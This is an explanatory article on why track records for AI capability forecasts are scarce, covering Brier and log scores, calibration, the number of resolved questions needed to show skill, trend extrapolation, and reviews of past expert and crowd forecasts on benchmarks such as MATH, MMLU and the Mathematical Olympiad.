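# Track records for forecasts of AI capabilities: why they are missing and how new algorithms disrupt them

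## What is a capability forecast, and how is it scored?

A capability forecast is a probability, or a probability distribution, for what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date or at a given scale. In 2022, for instance, participants in a forecasting tournament estimated when an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. The subject experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. Superforecasters are people whom researchers picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

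One miss of this kind proves little. An event with a true chance of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries, so the superforecasters may have made a sensible forecast and been unlucky. To tell bad luck from bad judgement, we need a track record, which is a set of forecasts recorded in advance and later resolved that we can use to estimate the skill of a forecaster or a method. To resolve a forecast question is to settle it by a stated rule once the outcome is known.

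Such a record would be useful because developers have to prepare safeguards for their next models, and governments have to write rules for them, before those models exist. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* commits developers who sign it to define tiers of risk and to describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require. They must also forecast when they expect to have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached, whether or not anyone knows how far to trust such forecasts. The forecast can be a date range or a probability distribution, and the developer has to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

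### What people forecast, and how soon they find out

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, and a typical question is whether the best score will pass some level by the end of the year. The survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* collected such forecasts, and its organisers could start grading them as soon as the year ended.

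But a benchmark becomes less useful once it saturates, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the authors checked, gives the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% around the time the test appeared in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts, and many later models scored in the high 80s. A question about MMLU scores would still resolve, but the answer would reveal little about which system was better.

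Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no maximum, though measuring a long horizon requires long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR defines it as the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take far less time or far more.

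A developer may also want to forecast the abilities of one particular model from its training plan. Such forecasts usually start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. (The AI Act uses the same quantity and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk.) Performance also depends on algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods that give the same performance for less compute, or performance that no affordable amount of compute gave before. To put hardware and methods on one scale, forecasters multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year and call the product effective compute. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2023, a training run of 10^25 operations counts as 4 × 10^25 in 2023 terms. The conversion is reasonable for methods that save compute.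 It is much less reliable for a method that achieves something no affordable training run could have achieved in 2023, because nobody observed how much compute would have matched it.

Forecasts about a planned model resolve once the model exists and someone has tested it, often within months. But each model provides only one occasion for a test, and a small update barely provides that. A model generation is a step from one model to another that is large enough to test a forecast of new capabilities. The field has not agreed on how large that step must be, and version numbers don't define it because developers choose them freely.

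The forecasts that matter most for safeguards concern danger thresholds, which are capabilities that a developer or regulator has named beforehand as reasons for stronger protection. The standard example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A forecast gives the probability that a model will cross the threshold by some date. Tests on each new model should settle whether it has, but they can be inconclusive. The International AI Safety Report (2026) records that several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices making such weapons. A forecaster who had put 30% on the threshold being crossed could not be cleanly scored on that result. Even a clear yes comes only once the model exists, when the forecast is no longer useful for preparing.

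Forecasts of when human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), will arrive can take decades to resolve, and the date depends on the definition. Among the definitions Sarma and colleagues collect, one requires systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, another requires systems that match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a third requires economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A system could meet the first definition and fall well short of the others. Predictions that AGI would arrive by dates now past have failed, but as Sarma and colleagues wrote early in 2026, nobody can yet compare a forecast with the arrival itself. They also warn that a forecaster who does well on short-range, well-specified questions may do badly on long-range, vague ones. A good record of forecasting benchmark results a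 year ahead is therefore weak support for a forecaster's AGI date.

### The Brier score and the log score

Scoring starts with a question that has only two possible answers. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) defines such a question as a yes-or-no statement together with a resolution rule that names the source for the outcome. For the Olympiad, a careful rule would specify who grades the solutions and how long the system may work on them.

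Let p be the stated probability of "yes", and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = (p − y)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Evaluators average these scores over all the questions. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

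The square is there for a reason. Take a forecaster who believes that the probability is q but states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her stated probability p doesn't affect the term q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. She therefore expects her best score when she reports exactly what she believes. If she believes 70% but reports 90%, her expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25, which is what she would get by answering 50%. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same mark.

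The log score is strictly proper too:

log score = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, the 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it does not. Higher is better here, and the best possible score is zero. The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize confident errors.

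| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

If a forecaster raises a probability from 90% to 99% and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score worsens by 0.17, but the loss on the log score doubles. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that occurs gets the worst possible Brier score, 1, and a log score of minus infinity. The choice of score matters for AI, where the most serious mistake may be giving a tiny probability to a capability that then appears. If the Olympiad estimates of 2.3% and 8.6% are treated as simple yes-or-no forecasts, their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, which are about equally bad, while their log scores of −3.77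 and −2.45 are much further apart.

This severity causes a problem when forecasting platforms settle questions wrongly, as they sometimes do. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that if these errors occur at a constant rate, a forecaster can improve her log score by moving extreme probabilities towards the middle, even when she believes the extremes. They recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

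Many capability forecasts are probability distributions, for example over next year's best score on a benchmark. The log score extends to these if one divides the range of possible results into intervals and takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the interval containing the result.

### Calibration and simple baselines

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. To measure calibration, evaluators sort the forecasts by probability into bins, such as ten of equal width, and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the share of its questions that resolved "yes".

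Calibration is desirable, but it is easy to achieve with uninformative forecasts. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred of her forecasts comes true, but she doesn't favor any cardinal over another. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. He is less well calibrated, because one in five of his 10% forecasts came true and none of his 0.5% forecasts did. His forecast is still more useful, and it does better on both scores, with an average Brier score of 0.0085 against her 0.0099 and an average log score of −0.032 against her −0.056.

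The same trick works for questions about AI. Suppose a fifth of the questions in a survey of AI progress resolve "yes", and a forecaster who guessed that share in advance answers 20% to every question. She is calibrated, but her answers don't help a developer decide which dangerous ability to prepare for first.

A related weakness is that scores depend on the questions asked. If events of some type happen with frequency b, a forecaster who always states b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty, so an average score of 0.05 could reflect great skill on coin-flip questions or no skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question set split evenly between the two types. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips averages about 0.125.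 A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips averages about 0.1 and ranks higher, although anyone who cares mainly about rare, dangerous capabilities would prefer the first forecaster.

Forecasts therefore need to be compared with a baseline, a mechanical forecast for the same questions that involves no judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute used two in its review of the 2022 tournament. One assumes that today's best benchmark score will still be the best on the closing date. The other extends the current trend. A forecaster who cannot beat the extended trend may still be right about many things, but her judgement has added nothing to it.

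Human forecasters also serve as a benchmark. As *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, recent studies often use "superforecaster level" to mean the performance of several expert forecasters' pooled answer, which may differ from the performance of any one of them.

### Few independent tests, and methods that change

The cleanest way to build a track record is to collect forecasts, wait, and score them. Since that can take years, researchers often run a backtest instead, giving a method only the data up to a past date and comparing its predictions with what followed. It is hard to keep later knowledge out of a backtest. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the visitor can already grade the answer, it must be yes, because no one could confirm a no until 2040. A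 researcher who backtests a formula for AI progress has a milder form of this problem, because she already knows which trends lasted when she chooses what to extrapolate.

Even after waiting for questions to resolve, scores can mislead because the outcomes of questions about the same period tend to be correlated. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who has to predict dozens of political and economic events of 2025, many of which depend on who wins the American presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner has a roughly even chance of scoring very well overall, and a much better chance of ranking first than one who honestly allows for both outcomes. Twenty questions about AI benchmarks in one year can be correlated in the same way, since most of the answers may depend on the same few new models. Statisticians describe this with the effective sample size,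 which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For AI capabilities, it may be far below the number of questions.

The other difficulty would remain even with plenty of tests. A track record supports a forecasting method only while conditions resemble those that produced the record, and AI developers constantly change how they build models. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), lists "unpredictable technical breakthroughs" among the reasons the technology's impacts are hard to forecast. A breakthrough can cause a trend break, a lasting change in the level or slope of a capability trend that the earlier data did not indicate. Reasoning models are the obvious recent candidate. Developers train these language models to work through a problem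 at length before answering, using reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely. Anyone who had fitted a curve to earlier language models then had to apply it to systems whose ability came partly from a training step that none of those earlier models had undergone.

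## How many resolved forecasts does it take to show skill?

Suppose two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions about events that each have a true chance of 70%. One says 70% every time and the other says 60%. The first forecaster is exactly right, but it takes about 660 independent questions before the scores are likely to show that she is better. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) calls forecasting "sample-hungry" for this reason. So many questions are needed because each one reveals only whether the event happened, not how likely it was.

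### Telling 70% from 60%

When the event happens, the two Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the first forecaster does better by 0.07. When it does not happen, they are 0.49 and 0.36, and she does worse by 0.13. Her average advantage per question is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The variance of that advantage from question to question is

0.7 × 0.07² + 0.3 × 0.13² − 0.01² = 0.0084

which gives a standard deviation of about 0.092, nine times the advantage itself. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the general formula. For forecasts q and q′ and a true chance p, the variance is 4p(1 − p)(q′ − q)².

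Averaging over n questions shrinks the standard deviation to 0.092/√n, which statisticians call the standard error. An evaluator who uses a two-sided 5% test declares one forecaster better only if the average advantage exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, because two equally good forecasters would differ by that much only 5% of the time. The evaluator also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference. For an 80% chance (statisticians say 80% power), the true advantage has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond the cut-off. So

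0.01 = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092/√n

n = 2.80² × 0.0084/0.01² ≈ 660

The log score would need about 690 questions, so switching scores doesn't help. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same kind of formula for comparing two language models on a benchmark. The number of questions depends mostly on how far apart the forecasters are:

| Second forecaster says (true chance 70%) | Average Brier advantage of the first | Independent questions needed |
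|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.0025 | 2,640 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 660 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 165 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 73 |

Halving the gap between two forecasters' probabilities quadruples the number of questions needed to show which forecaster is better. If the experts' Olympiad forecast of 8.6% had been the true chance, it would have taken about 620 questions of that kind to show that they were better forecasters than those who gave 2.3%.

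With only 100 questions, the forecaster who says 60% has about a 12% chance of finishing ahead, which happens if fewer than 65 of the events occur. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, considers a similar case in which the true chance is 50% and a forecaster is always 10 points off. Over 100 questions, that forecaster has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true chances, and over 400 questions the chance falls to 2%. MacKay won his department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002 over a colleague who had submitted the bookmakers' odds. A margin above 0.02 would have been convincing by his own rule of thumb, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

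All these figures assume that both forecasters answer the same questions. Much of the luck then cancels, because an unlikely outcome usually hurts both. If each answered a separate set of questions of the same kind, the variances of their scores would add up to 0.042 instead of 0.0084, and each would need about 3,300 questions. Comparing the average score from one survey of AI progress with that from another has the same disadvantage.

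Other calculations give numbers of the same order. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) designed a contest in which AI systems try to beat the prices on a prediction market, where traders bet on events. They estimate that detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved predictions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares a perfect forecaster with noisy ones. Even with a fairly large gap in skill, 100 questions produced a statistically significant difference less than half the time. A forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments.

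*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, gives a lower figure, on the order of 100 questions, for separating consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project, which first identified superforecasters, took nine months to reach that number. The figures are compatible if the aim is to separate very good forecasters from mediocre ones, because with 100 questions the formula above gives 80% power only when forecasts differ by 25 or 30 points.

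Collecting even 660 questions to test general forecasting skill is now practical. Bosse and colleagues had language models write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolve them the following January, with an estimated error rate of about 5%. The questions fell into twelve groups, including court cases, hurricanes, diplomacy and space launches, but none of the groups was about AI. A developer could use such a set to find a good general forecaster, but not to learn whether that person can forecast AI. Having more AI questions would not solve the problem by itself.

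### Why a hundred questions about AI may count as fifteen

The figure of 660 applies only if the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. More training compute or a better training method tends to raise a model's scores on mathematics, programming and science tests alike. If a developer postpones a release from December to January, that may also change the outcome of every question about the best score by the end of the year.

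The cost of this correlation is easy to derive. Suppose there are n questions in clusters of k, where each cluster holds the questions that one model generation settles. Let σ² be the variance of the score difference on a single question. Let ρ be the correlation between the differences on any two questions in the same cluster, and assume no correlation between clusters. The average over one cluster then has variance

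[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²]/k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

The first term in the bracket comes from the k questions themselves, the second from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. There are n/k clusters, so the average over all questions has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/n. An average over N independent questions would have variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

N = n/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If a forecaster answers questions on five model generations, with 20 benchmarks each and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3 between questions within a generation, the 100 questions have an effective sample size of 100/(1 + 19 × 0.3) = 100/6.7, or about 15. Adding benchmarks barely helps, because one generation cannot supply more than 1/ρ = 3.3 independent observations, and five cannot supply more than 17. At that rate, the 660 observations needed to tell 70% from 60% would take about 200 generations.

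The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Miller measured a related effect in tests of language models, where several questions often share a passage or a problem. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 questions. The true standard error of a model's score was 1.88 times the error calculated by treating the questions as independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ratio was about 3, so the questions provided roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. These correlations are among a model's answers, so they can't be applied directly to forecasts about models, but they show how much an analyst can overstate precision by treating related questions as independent.

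The correlation between score differences also depends on how the forecasters disagree. If one expects faster progress than the other on every benchmark, a single strong model makes the first look better on all of them, and the score differences are as correlated as the outcomes. If one expects fast progress in mathematics and slow progress in robotics while the other expects the reverse, a model that is strong at everything improves the first forecaster's scores in mathematics and the second's in robotics, so much of the correlation cancels. A set of AI questions is therefore better at showing who understands the differences between capabilities than who is right about the overall pace, which is usually what developers and regulators most want to know.

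### How far can a short trend be trusted?

Many capability forecasts extend a trend, so the number of past steps in the trend limits what anyone can know. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how large the errors should be when a forecaster extrapolates the falling cost of a technology. It models the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so they accumulate.

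A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average and extends it τ years ahead. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. The τ shocks still to come add a variance of τK². Her estimate of the drift also has an error, with variance K²/m, and she repeats that error in every future year. Over τ years it is multiplied by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add:

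error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

When the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, the second term is the larger one.

With five past changes and a forecast three steps ahead, the variance is K²(3 + 9/5) = 4.8K², and the standard deviation is about 2.2K. A forecaster who knew both the drift and K would need a 95% band of only ±1.96 × √3, or ±3.4 standard deviations of the yearly shock. Having to estimate the drift widens the band to ±4.3. If she also estimates K from the same five changes, she must replace 1.96 with 2.78, the value from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, to allow for the chance that those changes varied less than usual. The band becomes ±6.1 estimated standard deviations, nearly twice as wide as if she had known both the drift and K.

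As an example from AI, suppose the time horizon of the best models has doubled on average with each of the last five steps, and the changes had a standard deviation of half a doubling. The central forecast for three steps ahead is an eightfold increase. The 95% band extends about three doublings either way, from no increase to a roughly 65-fold increase.

Farmer and Lafond backtested their formula on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, including transistors, solar panels, plastics and Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent changes in cost. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond suggest this is because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, which the simple random walk does not allow for.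 Adding this correlation between successive years brought the predicted errors into line with the observed ones.

The result is encouraging for trend extrapolation, with some reservations. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the added correlation to match the size of the errors, so the good fit to that size is partly a result of their choice. The average correlation they estimated from the individual series was weaker and fitted the errors poorly. With their chosen value, the band in the example above would widen from ±6.1 to about ±7.5, although their corrected formula is only approximate for such short series. They also left out 13 technologies whose full records showed no clear improvement, which a forecaster at the time could not have known, but they report that the results change little when they vary which technologies they include.

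A single technology's record was usually too short to test anything, often only 15 or 20 data points, so Farmer and Lafond assumed that all technologies follow the same kind of process and pooled their errors. An AI forecaster who pooled errors across 50 benchmarks would gain much less, because all 50 scores depend on the same few models. Agreement between two extrapolation methods also doesn't count as two pieces of evidence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend costs over time with ones that relate costs to cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

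The formula also assumes that the drift stays constant, so it ignores trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some technologies in their data had such breaks, which they did not model. The breaks contributed to the errors they observed, but the forecasts remained useful on average. That supports extrapolation for technologies whose breaks are about as large and frequent as those in their data. It provides little evidence about extrapolation in a field where one new training method might change the pace on many tasks.

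A short record may not reveal a break in the trend. If the horizon in the time-horizon example began growing twice as fast immediately after the forecast, the expected growth would be six doublings instead of three, which is almost exactly the upper edge of the 95% band. The result would fall inside the band about half the time, and the old trend would appear to have continued.

### Luck among many forecasters

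So far the comparison has been between two forecasters chosen in advance. In practice, people often pick the best performer from a large field after the results are in. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows how misleading this can be.

One of his examples has 100 independent events, each with a true chance of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. A worse forecaster flips a coin before each question to decide whether to say 40% or 60%. She beats the perfect forecaster if she is on the right side of 50% for at least 56 questions, which has a chance of about 14%. If 20 people forecast this way, each with their own coin, the chance that none of them beats the perfect forecaster is 0.86 to the twentieth power, or about 5%. So there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them does, even though their forecasts contain no information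 about the events.

Aldous also simulated tournaments with 300 contestants of varying accuracy and 100 questions. When the field ranged from perfect forecasters to those with typical errors of 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers, so their scores were close. The scores of less accurate contestants varied more, and a few beat the best by luck. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, the better forecasters won more often.

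Aldous's model probably exaggerates the problem, as he partly concedes. It assumes that contestants make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong together. He also quotes evidence that superforecasters maintained their accuracy over hundreds of questions in the two years after researchers selected them. This is the right kind of check because a lucky first year doesn't improve results in the second. Similarly, someone who becomes known for correctly predicting a surprising AI advance should be judged on the predictions they make afterwards.

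An evaluator who can't wait for a second round can demand stronger evidence in the first. If 100 forecasters with no real advantage each take a test with a 5% error rate, about five will pass. To keep the chance that any of them passes by luck near 5%, the evaluator can lower the error rate for each test to 0.05%. This raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors, and telling 70% from 60% then takes about 1,570 questions instead of 660. The same correction applies to an analyst who tries many curves on old benchmark data and publishes the one that fits best.

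### What a handful of results can show

The few AI forecasts that have resolved can still teach us something, because the large samples are needed to detect small differences between forecasters, and some forecasts are badly wrong. If events have a true chance of 90% and one forecaster says 90% while another says 40%, about a dozen independent questions are enough to show that the first is better. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of two independent events and both happen, it is more reasonable to conclude that her probabilities were wrong than that a one-in-10,000 coincidence occurred.

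A reader commenting on *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* similarly objected that real differences in skill may be easier to detect than its simulation suggests, because average scores among the top 20 forecasters in a recent Metaculus tournament differed by about 0.05, as much as in the simulation's noisiest case. But some of that difference came from luck, so the forecasters differed less in skill than in their scores.

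Numerical outcomes are more informative than yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score on a benchmark using a normal distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the actual score is 60%. The result is four standard deviations from her mean, and under her distribution the chance of a miss that large was about 1 in 16,000. If the organisers had asked only whether the score would exceed 45%, she would have said 16%, and when it did she would have seemed only mildly unlucky. If her forecasts were consistently one standard deviation too low, about eight independent numerical results would be enough to detect the bias with 80% power.

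Eight benchmark scores from one model would not be enough, because they could all be high for the same reason. A forecaster can also avoid being refuted this way by giving very wide ranges, which may be honest when the trend is short. The test is also better for ruling out forecasters than for choosing among the rest. One result may be enough to discredit a confident forecast that AI progress will stall, but it can't show whether a developer should trust the person who gave a dangerous capability a 60% chance or the one who gave it 70%.

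## How accurate have expert and crowd forecasts of AI been?

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a song good enough for the top forty. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared their median answers with what AI systems had publicly achieved about five and a half years later. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become possible, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19.

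A forecaster who gave every task a 28% chance, the share the researchers expected overall, would have scored 0.22, so the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks improved the score by only about 0.03. Levermore's method probably understates their skill, because he mostly rounded their probabilities down to 10% or 50% instead of estimating them for the exact date. When he shuffled the dates among the tasks at random, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had a fair idea of which tasks would come first. When he multiplied or divided the predicted time to every task by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27, so they were about right on the overall pace too.

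The evidence is still weak. Levermore himself judged which tasks had become possible, and his 90% range was 7 to 15 tasks. The researchers' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song, they said in ten years, but when AI Impacts asked for the chance within ten years, they said 27.5%.

### The contest on MATH and MMLU

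Forecasters did much worse in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. His group had created MATH, a benchmark of math contest problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy, and offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025.

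The crowd predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported actual scores of 50.3% and about 68%, both far into the tails of the crowd's distributions. The crowd had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video-recognition benchmark, but slower on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

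The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been one day earlier. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution they could enter, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong general record, wrote in reply to Steinhardt that even without this limit, the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group called Samotsvety for a separate forecast with no limits on its shape, and the group had put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its distribution for 2026, four years after the actual result.

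Experts would probably have done no better than the crowd. Steinhardt thought the crowd's MATH forecasts were surprisingly high when he first saw them, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Forecasts were more accurate a year later. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, and in June 2023 the best MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the best MMLU score at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. The Hypermind crowd was about right on MATH but again far off on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts. He had listed most of the sources of improvement on MATH beforehand, but had forgotten that newer models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

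Two benchmarks are a small sample, and Steinhardt was grading his own forecasts. The comparison with 2022 is still useful because all these forecasters now knew that the top score on MATH had risen from about 7% to 50% in a year. Those who took that rise seriously forecast the next year well.

### Did the Metaculus crowd beat chance?

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a tournament on Metaculus, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found an average log score of 0.701, against 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site.

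On this version of the log score, a forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the question's whole range scores zero. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero. The gap between 0.701 and 2.17 suggests that the crowd knew less about AI than about other topics, but the two averages come from different questions and also depend on how wide a range the question writers chose. If a question allows answers from 0 to 100 and everyone knows that the result will be between 40 and 60, a forecaster can score log 5, or 1.6 in natural logarithms, just by spreading her probability evenly between 40 and 60. In an earlier and smaller Metaculus tournament on AI, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions, which could reflect better forecasters or easier questions.

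Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but he found biases within categories. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. Some of these questions had little to do with AI capabilities. For example, several were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

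In March 2023 an outside analyst calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for the Metaculus community's forecasts on a subset of yes-or-no AI questions and called this near chance, since answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Metaculus replied that, across all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions, the community scored 0.207 and the site's own forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records, scored 0.182. It also pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a score worse than 0.207 on any question whose true chance lies between 30% and 70%. A mediocre score may therefore reflect hard questions.

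Whether the crowd beat chance depends on what "chance" means. It did beat coin flips. If all 64 forecasts had been either 71% or 29%, a score of 0.207 would mean that the outcome the crowd favoured occurred about 45 times, and coin flips would do that well only about once in a thousand tries. But if 29% of the questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who answered 29% every time would also have scored about 0.207. Metaculus did not compare the crowd with that baseline.

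The community's advantage looked larger on 88 numerical questions. Metaculus scored these by averaging the Brier score over every question of the form "will the result be below x?" The community scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the range. But the even spread is a weak baseline, for the same reason as in Prieto's analysis.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

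The 2022 forecasts about Olympiad gold were made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October of that year, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on the four AI benchmarks.

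| Benchmark result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, the experts gave all four together about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depend on the same few years of progress in language models. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, they carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the ratio falls to roughly 9 to 1. That is still meaningful evidence that the experts judged AI progress better in 2022.

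Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public.

The errors on climate technology help explain why the experts' advantage disappeared. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI, where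 progress was fast.

Individual participants also failed to beat either the no-change baseline or the extended trend. Both baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline but not that it beat the trend.

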